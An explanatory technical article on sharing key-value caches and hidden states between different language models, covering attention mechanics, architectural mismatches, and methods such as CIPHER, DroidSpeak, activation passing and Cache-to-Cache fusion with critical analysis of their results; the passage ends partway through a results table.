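# Sharing key-value caches and hidden states between different language models

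## What caches and hidden states hold, and why models cannot simply swap them

Language models that work together normally exchange text, which one model writes token by token (a token is a word or a piece of a word) and another reads. Since 2023, researchers have also tried copying numbers directly from inside the first model, the sender, into the second, the receiver, which continues from them without a written message. These numbers come from either hidden states or the key-value cache. A *hidden state* is the vector that one layer outputs for one token and passes to the next layer. The *key-value cache*, or KV cache, stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every token at every attention layer, and the model uses it each time it produces another token.

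Sharing caches or hidden states is faster than sending text and may preserve detail that a written message would leave out, but no person can read what is sent. In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of eighteen such methods, Liu (2026) counts readability as the decisive advantage of ordinary text. The methods also need access to the internals of both models, so nearly all the experiments use models with published weights, most of them small. The transfer is simple between two copies of one model, but between different models it needs a *bridge*, a learned or computed map that turns the sender's states into a form the receiver can use.

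### One token through one layer

Qwen3-4B is an open model with four billion parameters that appears in much of this research. It first turns each token of its input into a vector of 2,560 numbers, the token's embedding. This vector passes through 36 layers, each of which adds something to it. The vector that leaves a layer is the token's hidden state at that layer.

Inside a layer, attention lets a token draw on the tokens before it. The layer multiplies the incoming hidden state $h_t$ of the token at position $t$ by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

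$$q_t = W_Q h_t, \qquad k_t = W_K h_t, \qquad v_t = W_V h_t.$$

It then takes the dot product of the query with the key of every token up to and including position $t$, divides by the square root of the vectors' length $d$, and applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the average of the values under those weights:

$$a_{ti} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti}\, v_i.$$

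If two tokens are in view and their scaled scores are 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is mostly the first token's value.

A layer runs this computation in parallel in many attention heads, which have separate matrices. Several heads usually share one set of keys and values to save memory. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this set a KV group in *See What I See, Know What I Think*. Each layer of Qwen3-4B has 32 query heads and 8 KV groups, so four heads share each group. The layer combines the heads' outputs, adds the result to the hidden state, and passes it through a feed-forward network and on to the next layer.

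A token does not attend to later tokens, so its key and value do not change as the text grows. The model therefore stores them in the KV cache. It does not need to keep the query, which is used only once, or the hidden state after the next layer has used it.

A token's cache entry also holds information about earlier text, because from the second layer on, its key and value are computed from a hidden state that already includes that information. In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this information survives in the cache. They gave models a history of facts followed by updates, blocked attention to the outdated records, and asked 600 questions about the state before the updates. Qwen3-4B still answered 74% correctly. When the researchers recomputed the later entries with the old records hidden throughout, leaving every token at its original position,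 accuracy fell to 32.7%. The entries of later tokens had therefore held much of what the model needed from the hidden records.

### Reading is fast, writing is slow

A model handles a prompt in two stages. During *prefill*, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and fills the cache. During *decoding*, it produces the answer one token at a time. Each new token requires another pass through every layer and adds an entry to the cache.

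The reading stage is much faster than the writing stage. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for a text exchange between two small models on one A100 graphics processor. The sender, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, took 21 milliseconds to read 103 tokens and 1,312 milliseconds to write an 80-token message, about eighty times as long per token. The receiver, Qwen3-0.6B, then took 32 milliseconds to read a 332-token prompt that included the message. Writing the message took more than four-fifths of the exchange's total time.

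A sender that passes its cache doesn't have to generate a text message. If the receiver uses that cache in place of its own, it also skips prefill, the step in which it would process the text. Some bridges don't skip this step. With the fuser that Fu and colleagues built, for example, both models process the prompt before their caches are combined. Skipping prefill makes little difference with models this small and prompts this short, but it matters when a large receiver would otherwise have to process a long conversation, because prefill takes more compute as the model and the prompt grow. If the sender has only processed a document, it can forward the document without generating anything, so passing the cache saves only the receiver's prefill.

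### 147 kilobytes for one token

Qwen3-4B has 36 layers with 8 KV groups each, 288 groups in all. Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, gives the length of each key and each value as 128 numbers. One token therefore leaves behind

$$288 \times 2 \times 128 = 73{,}728$$

numbers. At 16 bits each they fill 147,456 bytes, or about 147 kilobytes. A hidden state from a single layer is far smaller, 2,560 numbers or about 5 kilobytes per token.

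The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, so identifying one token takes $\log_2 151{,}669$, or about 17.2 bits. The cache entry takes up nearly 70,000 times as much space. The gap is smaller for whole messages, because a written message is usually longer than the question that prompted it. Chen and colleagues estimate that each cache they transfer among Qwen3 models takes up 27 to 30 megabytes, while the text a sender would have written takes up 3 to 4 kilobytes.

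Some authors treat this gap as a measure of how much more a cache or hidden state can convey. Liu compares the 15 to 17 bits of one sampled token with the raw capacity of the hidden state behind it, more than 40,000 bits, and argues that sampling discards the alternatives and the model's uncertainty among them. Sampling does discard that information, but the comparison is between the hidden state's capacity and the token's content, and a hidden state can hold far less information than its capacity allows.

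No text precedes the first token of a prompt, so its cache entry depends only on the token and the sender's weights. The vocabulary has 151,669 tokens, so there are at most 151,669 possible entries, and someone who knows the weights can learn no more than 17.2 bits from the entry, whatever its size. Each further token adds at most another 17.2 bits. For that person, a question of 184 tokens, the average that Chen and colleagues report for one of their senders, carries at most about 400 bytes of information, although its cache in Qwen3-4B's format occupies 27 megabytes.

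A cache can add to the text only what the sender's weights computed from it, but that may still be valuable. Suppose the prompt asks which river flows through Vienna, and the sender learned the answer in training while the receiver did not. The sender's later layers may hold something close to "Danube" before it has written a word, and the receiver could not have worked that out from the question. In principle the sender could also have written the answer down, and Liu grants that a message of several tokens carries more than one token does. The case for the cache therefore depends on whether sharing it takes fewer resources than writing a message, and on whether that message would in practice have included the useful part, and byte counts can't settle either question.

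### When the receiver has read the same text, and when it has not

A cache therefore serves one of two purposes, depending on what the receiver has already read. In *shared-context transfer*, the sender and receiver have read the same input, so the cache can help only through the sender's knowledge or processing. In *different-context transfer*, the sender has read something the receiver has not, so the cache must also carry the content of that text. Chen and colleagues call these regimes context-aware and context-unaware. In their context-unaware regime, the receiver sees only an instruction to respond, without the question or the answer options.

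Some cases are mixed. In another of their experiments, two senders each read a document before anyone asks a question, and a third model later receives the question along with some irrelevant documents of its own.

The right baseline depends on whether the two models share a context. When they do, the receiver may answer correctly without help, so a bridge that transmits nothing useful can still score fairly well. A useful bridge therefore has to beat the receiver's score alone. When the contexts differ, a receiver without the message can only guess, which makes success easier to interpret. The harder baseline in that case is text, because the sender can forward everything it read at 17 bits a token.

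### Five differences a bridge must handle

Each model family has its own tokenizer, so two models can cut the same text into different tokens. *Ministral 3* (2026), the report on a family of models from the French company Mistral, gives a vocabulary of 131,000 tokens, while Qwen3 has 151,669. Suppose the sender cuts "tokenizer" into "token" and "izer" while the receiver cuts it into "to", "ken" and "izer". The sender's cache then has two entries where the receiver's would have three, and the receiver's "to" has no counterpart. To train a bridge from Mistral-7B to Qwen3-4B, Chen and colleagues compared only the positions where both models finish a token at the same character. In this example, that leaves two of the receiver's three tokens.

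**Layers.** Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers and Qwen3-4B has 36, so connecting them requires a rule for which sender layer feeds which receiver layer. Fu and colleagues pair the last layer with the last and count backwards. Chen and colleagues pair layers at the same relative depth. If Qwen3-0.6B is the receiver and layers are numbered from zero, its layer 14 gets sender layer 22 under the first rule and layer 18 under the second. Neither rule is based on proof that the paired layers perform the same function.

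**KV groups.** Models divide their keys and values differently even when the totals are similar. *ArchSpace* (2026), a study that trains and compares model designs, includes an OLMo 3-style design with 32 groups per layer and 64 numbers per key. Qwen3-4B has 8 groups per layer and 128 numbers per key. A key from the first design would fill only half the space for a key in Qwen3-4B, and the first design has four times as many keys per layer. Hybrid models add another complication because some of their layers have no ordinary KV cache. In the study's Qwen3.5 design, only every fourth layer has one.

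**Rotary positions.** The attention formula above contains nothing about word order. Most current models supply it through *rotary position encoding*, which groups the numbers of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Write $U(\phi)$ for a rotation by the angle $\phi$, and $\bar q$ and $\bar k$ for one pair of the query and the key before rotation. For a query at position $m$ and a key at position $i$, the pair contributes to the score

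$$\big(U(m\theta)\,\bar q\big)^{\top} U(i\theta)\,\bar k \;=\; \bar q^{\top}\, U\big((i-m)\theta\big)\, \bar k .$$

The two rotations partly cancel, so position enters only through the distance $i - m$, as *Keep Images in Sight* (2026) derives. Values are not rotated.

Cached keys usually already include the rotation, although some software stores them unrotated and rotates them when it reads them. *KVBoost* (2026), which describes a system for reusing stored pieces of cache, gives the example of a key computed at position 50 and reused at position 1,050. Before reusing the key, the system must rotate it by the angle that corresponds to the extra 1,000 positions.

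The angles themselves differ between models. A constant called the base sets how fast each pair turns, and it is 1,000,000 in Qwen3 and 500,000 in the OLMo 3 design. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of open models from Google that use two bases within one model, 1,000,000 in the layers that attend to the whole text and 10,000 in those that attend only to a nearby window. For keys of 128 numbers at position 1,000, the pair in the middle of the vector has turned by 57 degrees with a base of 1,000,000, by 81 degrees with 500,000, and by one full turn plus 213 degrees with 10,000.

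This difference, at least, can be corrected exactly. A bridge can undo the sender's rotation, map the keys, and apply the receiver's rotation, as Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026) do in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*. Training a bridge to learn the correction is riskier. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) describes a translator trained on rotated keys for a receiver that uses no rotation. On prompts of up to 8,000 tokens, the longest in the translator's training, the receiver retrieved a planted fact 95% of the time. At 32,000 tokens it did so 25% of the time, compared with 95% when the translator was trained on keys from before the rotation. The translator trained on rotated keys had learned to undo the rotation only at the positions it had seen.

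**Learned coordinates.** If two models match in all the respects above, their caches have the same shape, and each number in one has an obvious position in the other. The caches may still be incompatible, because nothing in training fixes what each number in a key or value represents.

### A quarter turn

A two-dimensional example shows this. Suppose model A has the query $(1,0)$ and two cached keys, $(2,0)$ for the token "Danube" and $(0,2)$ for the token "the". The dot products are 2 and 0, so without the division by $\sqrt{d}$, A puts 88% of its attention on "Danube".

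Model B is model A with the outputs of its query and key matrices rotated by 90 degrees. Its query is $(0,1)$ and its keys are $(0,2)$ and $(-2,0)$. The dot products are still 2 and 0, because rotating two vectors together doesn't change the angle between them. B therefore gives the same output as A on every input.

If B uses A's cache, B's query $(0,1)$ scores 0 against the key $(2,0)$ for "Danube" and 2 against the key $(0,2)$ for "the". This reverses B's attention weights, putting 88% on "the", even though every vector has the right length and is in the right slot.

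| | Key for "Danube" | Key for "the" | Attention on "Danube" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's query, A's cache | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 88% |
| B's query, B's cache | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) | 88% |
| B's query, A's cache | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 12% |

The same freedom exists in full-sized attention heads. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) shows that rotating a head's query and key weights together leaves its attention unchanged, and that a rotation of the output weights can cancel a rotation of the value weights. Rotary encoding limits which rotations work for keys. A rotation that mixes pairs turning at different speeds would disrupt the position information, but a rotation within a pair, like the one above, still works. *Codec-Gauge* (2026) uses this freedom to make the cache compress better. It leaves the model's weights fixed, rotates the cached keys and values before compression, and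 rotates them back when the model uses them.

Hidden states have no privileged coordinates either. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves that one can rewrite the weights of a transformer block with a simple form of normalisation so that it accepts a rotated hidden state and returns the original output, rotated the same way.

Separately trained models differ by more than such rotations. They have learned from different data or with different capacity, and may not represent the same things at all. A bridge between them therefore has to approximate the conversion, which would be easy if it only required finding a rotation and reversing it.

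### From copies to strangers

A bridge has less of this to deal with when the two models are closely related. Two copies of one model share every weight, so they compute the same cache from the same text, and the receiver can use the sender's cache directly. Only the positions may need adjusting, if the receiver places the cache after other text.

Fine-tuned versions of one base model have the same tokenizer and tensor shapes, and their coordinates have had less opportunity to diverge because training started from the same weights. Reusing one model's cache unchanged in another can still reduce accuracy. DroidSpeak, a 2024 system for such models, reuses most of the cache and, according to Khare, recomputes the layers that matter most.

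Different sizes within a family share a tokenizer and much of their training data, but each size has its own weights and often its own number of layers. Some pairs match in shape. Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B both have 28 layers with 8 groups of 128 numbers, and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both have 36 layers. Khare used these pairs to test whether one model could use another's cache without conversion. Both models read the same question, and the receiver then answered from the sender's cache instead of its own. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing scores about 25%.

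| Sender → receiver | Receiver with its own cache | Receiver with the sender's cache |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B → Qwen3-0.6B | 52.7% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen3-1.7B | 73.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3-4B → Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B → Qwen3-4B | 87.0% | 83.5% |

The smaller pair dropped to chance-level accuracy in both directions, as expected for models with unrelated coordinates. Surprisingly, the last row shows that Qwen3-4B worked well with an unconverted cache from Qwen3-8B, which suggests that the two models share much of their internal layout. It is unclear why they share it, or why the reverse direction works so much worse. The swap still lowered Qwen3-4B's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark, from 41.1% to 27.8%.

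Matching the size and number of KV groups does not guarantee that a bridge between two models will work. Using a fitted linear map, Heo and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B kept 98% of its own accuracy, averaged over five benchmarks, when it used the cache from Qwen3-14B. Ministral 3 14B kept only 42% when it used the cache from Ministral 3 8B.

Models from different families can differ in all five respects at once. Ministral 3 8B and Qwen3-4B both have 8 KV groups per layer, but Ministral has 34 layers and Qwen has 36. They also split text into different tokens, and their coordinates come from separate training runs at different companies.

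## Before October 2025: first exchanges of internal states between models

The idea that one neural network could continue from another's internal states comes from research on image recognition. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) investigated whether networks with different weights capture the same visual information. They replaced the first layers of AlexNet, an image classifier, with the first layers of another network. They joined the two parts with a *stitching layer*, a small bank of linear filters, which they trained on labelled images so that the combined network would classify well.

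AlexNet's first choice was wrong on 43% of the test images. When a trained stitching layer joined its later layers to all five convolutional layers of another network trained on the same images, the error was 50%. The error rose to 65% when the convolutional layers came from a network trained to recognise places. Without a trained stitching layer, it was above 99%, because the numbers in one network do not correspond to those in the other.

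Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned this into a measure. Let $B_{\le \ell}$ be the first $\ell$ layers of network B, $A_{>\ell}$ the remaining layers of network A, $s$ the stitching layer and $L$ the test error. The stitching penalty is

$$\min_s L\big(A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ B_{\le \ell}\big) - L(A).$$

When researchers joined the early layers of one image network to the later layers of another with the same architecture but different random starting weights, accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points, wherever they joined them. A network trained on 10,000 images became more accurate when they replaced its early layers with those of a network trained on 25,000.

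A low penalty doesn't prove that the two networks represent the same content. Suppose A distinguishes cats from dogs by their ears and B by their fur. A stitching layer that turns B's fur signal into A's ear signal produces a good classifier, although B's states contain nothing about ears. A flexible enough stitching layer could also learn the task itself, as Bansal and colleagues acknowledge. They checked for this by stitching in an untrained network, and the penalty was high, especially at later layers. That makes it unlikely that the stitching layer learned the whole task by itself, but the two trained networks could still rely on different features.

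### Describing a vector by its angles

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, tried to avoid training a join for every pair. They assumed that separately trained networks arrange their vectors in nearly the same shape, so that the angles between vectors agree even where the coordinates don't. They picked a fixed set of example inputs, the anchors $a_1,\dots,a_m$, and replaced the vector $e_x$ of each input $x$ with its cosine similarities to the anchors' vectors:

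$$r(x) = \big(\cos(e_x, e_{a_1}),\ \dots,\ \cos(e_x, e_{a_m})\big).$$

In the quarter-turn example, the key for "Danube" is $(2,0)$ in one model and $(0,2)$ in the other. In both models, it is at right angles to the key for "the", so its description relative to "the" is the same.

The researchers tested this on Word2Vec and FastText, two published collections of word vectors trained on different data. They used 300 anchor words and compared about 20,000 others. The average cosine similarity between a word's two vectors rose from 0.01 to 0.86 after the conversion. The finer structure agreed less well, as only about half of a word's ten nearest neighbours in one collection were also among its ten nearest in the other.

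A network can use such a description only if it has been trained to take similarities as input. Existing language models take their own vectors instead, so the method suggested that one model's states might be convertible into another's but did not provide a way to convert them.

### CIPHER: averages in place of words

In a debate between language models, each model answers a question, receives the other's answer and revises its own, usually over several rounds. Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, changed what the models exchange. A model normally computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token and discards the rest. Their method, CIPHER, sends the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities:

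$$\bar e_t = \sum_{i=1}^{V} p_{t,i}\, e_i,$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary size, $p_{t,i}$ the probability of token $i$ at step $t$, and $e_i$ its embedding. If a model gives "9" a probability of 0.6 and "6" a probability of 0.4, a text message will usually contain only "9". CIPHER sends $0.6\,e_9 + 0.4\,e_6$, so the receiver also gets the alternative. The sender feeds the same average back into itself before producing the next one. People can read an approximation of the message by replacing each vector with the nearest token embedding.

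These averages contain only the information in the output probabilities and are not hidden states from the middle of a network. They enter the receiver at the input layer, where it normally receives embeddings. CIPHER also produces one vector per step, so it is no faster than generating text.

Pham and colleagues ran three-round debates between two copies of LLaMA2-70B, and between two copies of the older LLaMA-65B, on five reasoning tests. CIPHER scored 0.8 to 4.8 percentage points higher than text debate. It scored 0.2 to 8.0 points higher than a simpler method, which takes the majority answer from five independent attempts by one model. Some of these differences are tiny. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, LLaMA2-70B scored 66.0% with CIPHER and 64.8% with text, a difference of two or three answers on 200 test questions.

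There is better evidence that the alternatives matter. Accuracy stayed close to that of full CIPHER when the researchers sent averages only at steps where the model was uncertain, but dropped sharply when they sent them only at confident steps.

The CIPHER experiments also included debates between LLaMA-65B and LLaMA2-70B. The two models share a tokenizer but have different embeddings, so the sender's probabilities weight the receiver's embeddings, without a learned bridge. On arithmetic problems, LLaMA-65B improved from 35.0% before the exchange to 62.5% after it. With text it improved from 32.5% to 60.5%, a gain half a percentage point larger. CIPHER's higher final score for this model therefore reflects its higher score before the exchange.

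### DroidSpeak: recomputing the layers that matter

In November 2024, Liu, Huang and colleagues published *DroidSpeak* (presented at the NSDI networking conference in 2026), a system that shares the KV cache between fine-tuned versions of one base model to save computing time when they process the same text. For instance, a model that tests code has to read the whole conversation in which another model wrote it. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a 40,000-token input, prefill takes 4 seconds, while reusing a finished cache takes 0.08 seconds.

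Reusing the whole cache saved the most time but lost too much accuracy. On HotpotQA, a test whose questions require facts from several documents, it cut the receiver's score by more than half for most of the eight model pairs. The researchers then reused the sender's cache in one layer at a time and recomputed the others. A layer was critical if reusing it alone lowered the score by more than 10%, and on average only 11% of layers were. The critical layers differed between model pairs but varied little between inputs, so the researchers could find them in advance.

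Recomputing only those layers turned out to be a poor solution. A layer computes its keys and values from the hidden states that enter it for every token of the text. A receiver that has skipped the layers below doesn't have these hidden states, so DroidSpeak takes them from the sender. Because the sender has different weights, its hidden states introduce an error that spreads through the recomputed layers.

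In one pair of models, the critical layers were 16 to 18, 20, and 25 to 27. Recomputing only these seven layers would require the sender's hidden states at three points. Recomputing all twelve layers from 16 to 27 requires them at only one point, and the output error was much lower.

DroidSpeak therefore looks for one unbroken run of layers to recompute. Before deployment, it measures the receiver's score with different runs on 50 HotpotQA contexts and chooses the shortest run that keeps the score within a set tolerance, 5% in the main tests. A model with 32 layers has 528 possible runs, and the search takes about three hours for Llama-3-8B on one A100 processor. Testing layers two at a time cuts the search to about an hour. In use, the receiver starts recomputing as soon as the sender's hidden states arrive, while the rest of the cache is still loading.

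Across the eight pairs, which included compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama models, prefill was 1.7 to 3.1 times faster than without sharing, and 2.1 times faster on average. A cluster of 16 processors handled two to four times as many requests before delays built up. Liu and colleagues call the loss of quality negligible, which in the throughput tests meant a drop of at most 1%.

In every test, the receiver was the better model for the task, and the goal was to match its score with its own cache. The results therefore show that sharing a cache between closely related models can save time. The tests were not designed to show whether the receiver can gain knowledge from the other model's cache.

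### One activation at a middle layer

Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, passed on a single hidden state, or activation. They run the sender up to layer $k$ and take the hidden state $a$ of its last token. They stop the receiver after layer $j$, merge $a$ into the hidden state $b$ of the receiver's last token, and let the receiver continue from there. They tried three ways of merging:

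$$f(a,b) = a + b, \qquad f(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b), \qquad f(a,b) = a.$$

The third replaces the receiver's vector with the sender's. In the first experiments, the two models were copies of the same Llama model that had read different texts. In the Countries game, the sender read a sentence such as "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens", and the receiver had to name the country Alice was in. In Tip Sheets, the sender read company news, and the receiver had to choose an investment. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with $k = j = 26$.

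| Game and model | No message | Text | Sum | Mean | Replace | One model with both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, 3B | 0 | 69 | 34 | 36 | 78 | 84 |
| Countries, 8B | 2 | 77 | 71 | 70 | 83 | 86 |
| Tip Sheets, 3B | 38.6 | 74.3 | 50 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| Tip Sheets, 8B | 54.3 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 92.9 | 95.7 | 100 |

Replacement worked best. Ramesh and Li suggest that a replaced vector is still one the receiver could have produced itself, whereas a sum is about twice the usual length. The receiver can lose its own last vector because the states of its earlier tokens still hold most of the question. A vector from one copy clearly conveyed something the other copy had not read. The size of the advantage over text is less certain, because the researchers chose layer 26 after trying every pair of layers from 1 to 30 on these same two games, and because each game requires only one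 short fact.

They next used LLaMA-3.2-3B as the sender and LLaMA-3.1-8B as the receiver, and gave both the same question. The sender's hidden state has 3,072 numbers and the receiver's 4,096, so replacement overwrites the last 3,072 and leaves the first 1,024 alone. As an option, the researchers first multiplied the sender's vector by a learned matrix $W$. They fitted it on $N = 3{,}072$ sentences of web text by minimising

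$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\lVert z_i - W y_i \big\rVert^2,$$

where $y_i$ and $z_i$ are the two models' last-token states for sentence $i$. The text baseline was a two-round debate. All the tests except Biographies and GSM8K are subjects from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.

| Test (accuracy, %) | Receiver alone | Text debate | Replace | Replace, with $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 83.9 | 80.2 | 84.6 | 86.8 |
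| GSM8K | 60 | 75 | 64 | 66 |
| High school psychology | 65 | 83 | 85 | 70 |
| Formal logic | 42 | 37 | 47 | 35 |
| College biology | 50 | 71 | 78 | 79 |
| Professional law | 20 | 30 | 30 | 45 |
| Public relations | 53 | 63 | 74 | 63 |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 27.0%" over text is relative and refers to formal logic, where accuracy rose from 37% to 47%. On GSM8K, text debate scored 11 points higher. Across the 57 MMLU subjects, replacement without $W$ averaged 62.7% against 60.7% for text debate, scoring higher on 35 subjects, the same on 13 and lower on 9. Using $W$ raised scores on some tests and lowered them on others. Fitting the matrix on GSM8K's training problems raised the GSM8K score to 78%, above text debate, but meant no longer using one matrix for every task.

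The improvement over the receiver alone is hard to interpret. Random guessing on MMLU scores about 25%, yet on professional law the receiver alone scored 20% and the sender alone scored zero. Scores that low suggest that many answers were marked wrong because of their format. If so, anything that led the receiver to state its choice clearly would have raised its score, regardless of what the sender's vector contained. Ramesh and Li could have tested this by giving the receiver a vector from a different question, but they report no such control.

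They also estimate that their method needs less than a quarter of the compute that passing text does. But in their formula, the model processes the full prompt again for every token it writes, which a KV cache avoids. If the prompt, message and answer are 100 tokens each and the two models are the same size, passing an activation takes about a third of the compute of passing text by their formula, and nearly three-fifths with caching.

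### Different families, different tokenizers and whole caches

Ramesh and Li also tried models from different families, without a learned map. A hidden state from Qwen2.5-1.5B raised LLaMA-3.2-3B's score on GSM8K from 58% to 75%, the same score as text debate, but made almost no difference on Biographies. With Gemma-2-2B as the receiver, the same sender raised the GSM8K score from 45% to 55% and lowered the Biographies score from 83% to 73%. The different tokenizers caused no difficulty because the sender passed only the last token's vector, which left no other positions to match.

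It is unclear why an unconverted vector from an unrelated model should help. Ramesh and Li suggest, among other explanations, that the receiver keeps enough of its own context to work despite a single foreign vector. That would explain why the replacement does little harm, but not why it helps, since the same would be true of a vector that conveyed nothing.

With the two Llama models, accuracy fell on five of the seven tests when the researchers added the sender's hidden states at every token instead of only the last. On the public relations test, it fell from 37% to 26%, while the receiver alone scored 53%.

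Sharing a whole KV cache means transferring much more data. DroidSpeak could do this because its models had the same architecture and a common base, but, as Khare points out, it did not address models of different sizes and capabilities. CIPHER worked between two separately trained models, but only because they had the same vocabulary. In mid-2025, none of these methods could transfer a whole cache between models from different families.

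## October 2025: Cache-to-Cache fusion

In October 2025, Fu and colleagues, a team led from Tsinghua University, published Cache-to-Cache (C2C), a method that combines whole KV caches from models of different families. The paper was accepted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Both models read the same prompt, and a trained network called the fuser uses the sender's cache to adjust the receiver's. The receiver then generates the answer from its adjusted cache, without the sender generating any text.

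### Two preliminary experiments

Fu and colleagues first checked whether changing a question's cache can improve the answer and whether a network can convert one model's cache into another's, since this plan depends on both.

Models often answer more accurately when the prompt begins with a few solved examples. The model may benefit because it attends to the examples while it writes, or because reading them changes the keys and values it then computes for the question. To separate these effects, the researchers ran a model on the examples $E$ followed by the question $X$, deleted the examples' cache entries, and kept only the question's:

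$$\mathcal{C}^*(X) = \mathcal{C}_{[|E|\,:\,|E|+|X|]}(E \oplus X).$$

Here $\oplus$ joins two texts, $|\cdot|$ counts tokens, and the subscript selects the positions to keep. The resulting cache has the same length as the cache of the question alone.

On MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of MMLU questions, the model scored 58.42% without examples and 63.39% with them. It still scored 62.34% after the examples' entries were deleted, so about four-fifths of the benefit was in the question's own entries. Zhou and colleagues later found, similarly, that a model could still answer questions about outdated records after they hid those records from it.

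The effect varied by layer. When the researchers used the enriched entries in only one of the 28 layers at a time, accuracy fell for 26 of them, to 54.24% at worst, and rose by at most 0.10 percentage points for the other two. Enriching only the ten best layers worked better than enriching all 28, which gave them the idea of a gate for each layer. However, they ranked the layers and compared the selections on the same benchmark, which gave the ten best layers an advantage.

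That experiment used one model at a time and needed no conversion. In the second experiment, Fu and colleagues trained a three-layer network to convert the last-layer cache of Qwen3-4B into that of Qwen3-0.6B. The training minimised the squared difference between the network's output and the cache that Qwen3-0.6B computed itself. They then plotted 300 samples with t-SNE, which draws long vectors as points on a plane and tries to keep similar vectors close together. The two models' original caches were far apart, and the converted caches fell inside the region occupied by Qwen3-0.6B's own.

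The converted caches filled only part of that region. Fu and colleagues infer that the larger model's understanding of a text does not fully cover the smaller one's. But the training method could also explain the gap. When a network cannot predict a target exactly, it minimises squared error by predicting an average, and averages vary less than the targets. The converted caches would therefore bunch together even if the network were the limitation, not Qwen3-4B. The plot also does not show whether Qwen3-0.6B could have answered a question from a converted cache.

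### The fuser, step by step

The fuser works token by token, so each receiver token needs a matching token in the sender's cache. The software converts the receiver's token back into text and splits that text with the sender's tokenizer. Usually this gives a single token. If it gives several, the software keeps the longest. For example, if "tokenizer" is one token for the receiver but "token" and "izer" for the sender, the software matches it with "token". Keeping the first token instead of the longest gave the same alignment for more than 80% of sequences.

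Model families also use different markers to separate the user's turns from the model's. These markers have no content to match, so the software pads the shorter run until both have the same length. Because the pairing is position by position, C2C works only when both models read the same text. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) set out to remove this restriction in *Latent Cache Flow*.

Next, the software pairs the two models' layers, starting from the last and working backwards. When Qwen3-0.6B is the receiver, this leaves the first eight layers of Qwen3-4B unused. Fu and colleagues also tried pairing layers at the same relative depth, which was slightly less accurate in their tests.

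Each receiver layer $n$ has its own fuser $\mathcal{F}_n$. It takes the receiver's cache $\mathcal{C}_n(X)$ for the prompt $X$ and the cache $\mathcal{C}^{S}_{\mathcal{G}(n)}(X)$ of the sender layer that the pairing rule $\mathcal{G}$ assigns to layer $n$. If the receiver has $N$ layers, the fused cache is

$$\mathcal{C}^{\mathcal{F}}(X) = \big\{\, \mathcal{F}_n\big(\mathcal{C}_n(X),\ \mathcal{C}^{S}_{\mathcal{G}(n)}(X)\big) \,\big\}_{n=1}^{N}.$$

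Inside each fuser are two networks of the same design, one for keys and one for values. Rossi and colleagues describe the key network in detail. It joins the two models' keys for a token into one long vector and mixes them with a linear layer and a small neural network. The result goes to two branches. One produces a change $\Delta_K$ in the shape of the receiver's keys, and the other produces a weight for each KV group, which varies with the input. A gate $g_K$ turns the change on or off for the whole layer. With $R_K$ for the receiver's original keys and $\alpha_K$ for the weights, the new keys are

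$$R'_K = R_K + g_K\,(\alpha_K \odot \Delta_K),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each group's change by that group's weight. If the receiver's key is $(1, 0)$, the change is $(0.5, 2)$, the weight is 0.1 and the gate is open, the new key is $(1.05, 0.2)$. If the gate is closed, the key remains $(1, 0)$.

The gate is exactly 0 or 1 after training, but during training it takes values in between, with some random noise, so that it can change gradually. A temperature setting that falls from 1 to 0.001 pushes it towards 0 or 1.

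The fuser adds a change to the receiver's keys and values, so it never completely overwrites the receiver's own representation of the prompt. The fuser takes both caches as input, but nothing in its training prevents it from learning to compute a useful change from the receiver's cache alone.

Both language models' weights stay fixed during training. The models read a prompt, the fuser combines their caches, and the receiver predicts each token of a reference response from the combined cache. The prediction errors are used to update the fuser. Fu and colleagues trained on the first 500,000 examples of OpenHermes 2.5, a general collection of instructions and responses. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as sender and Qwen3-0.6B as receiver, one pass through the data took 5.6 hours, or about 45 GPU hours. The fuser for this pair has 478 million parameters, four-fifths as many as the receiver.

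### Results with Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver

The main experiments use four multiple-choice tests: MMLU-Redux, OpenBookQA, ARC-Challenge and the Chinese-language C-Eval. The models are prompted to name an option without explaining it. In the text baseline, the sender writes a message, which the receiver reads along with the question. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with averages calculated from the paper's figures.

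| | MMLU-Redux | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | C-Eval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 35.53 | 39.20 | 41.04 | 32.04 | 36.95 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B alone | 38.42 | 45.60 | 42.09 | 40.21 | 41.58 |
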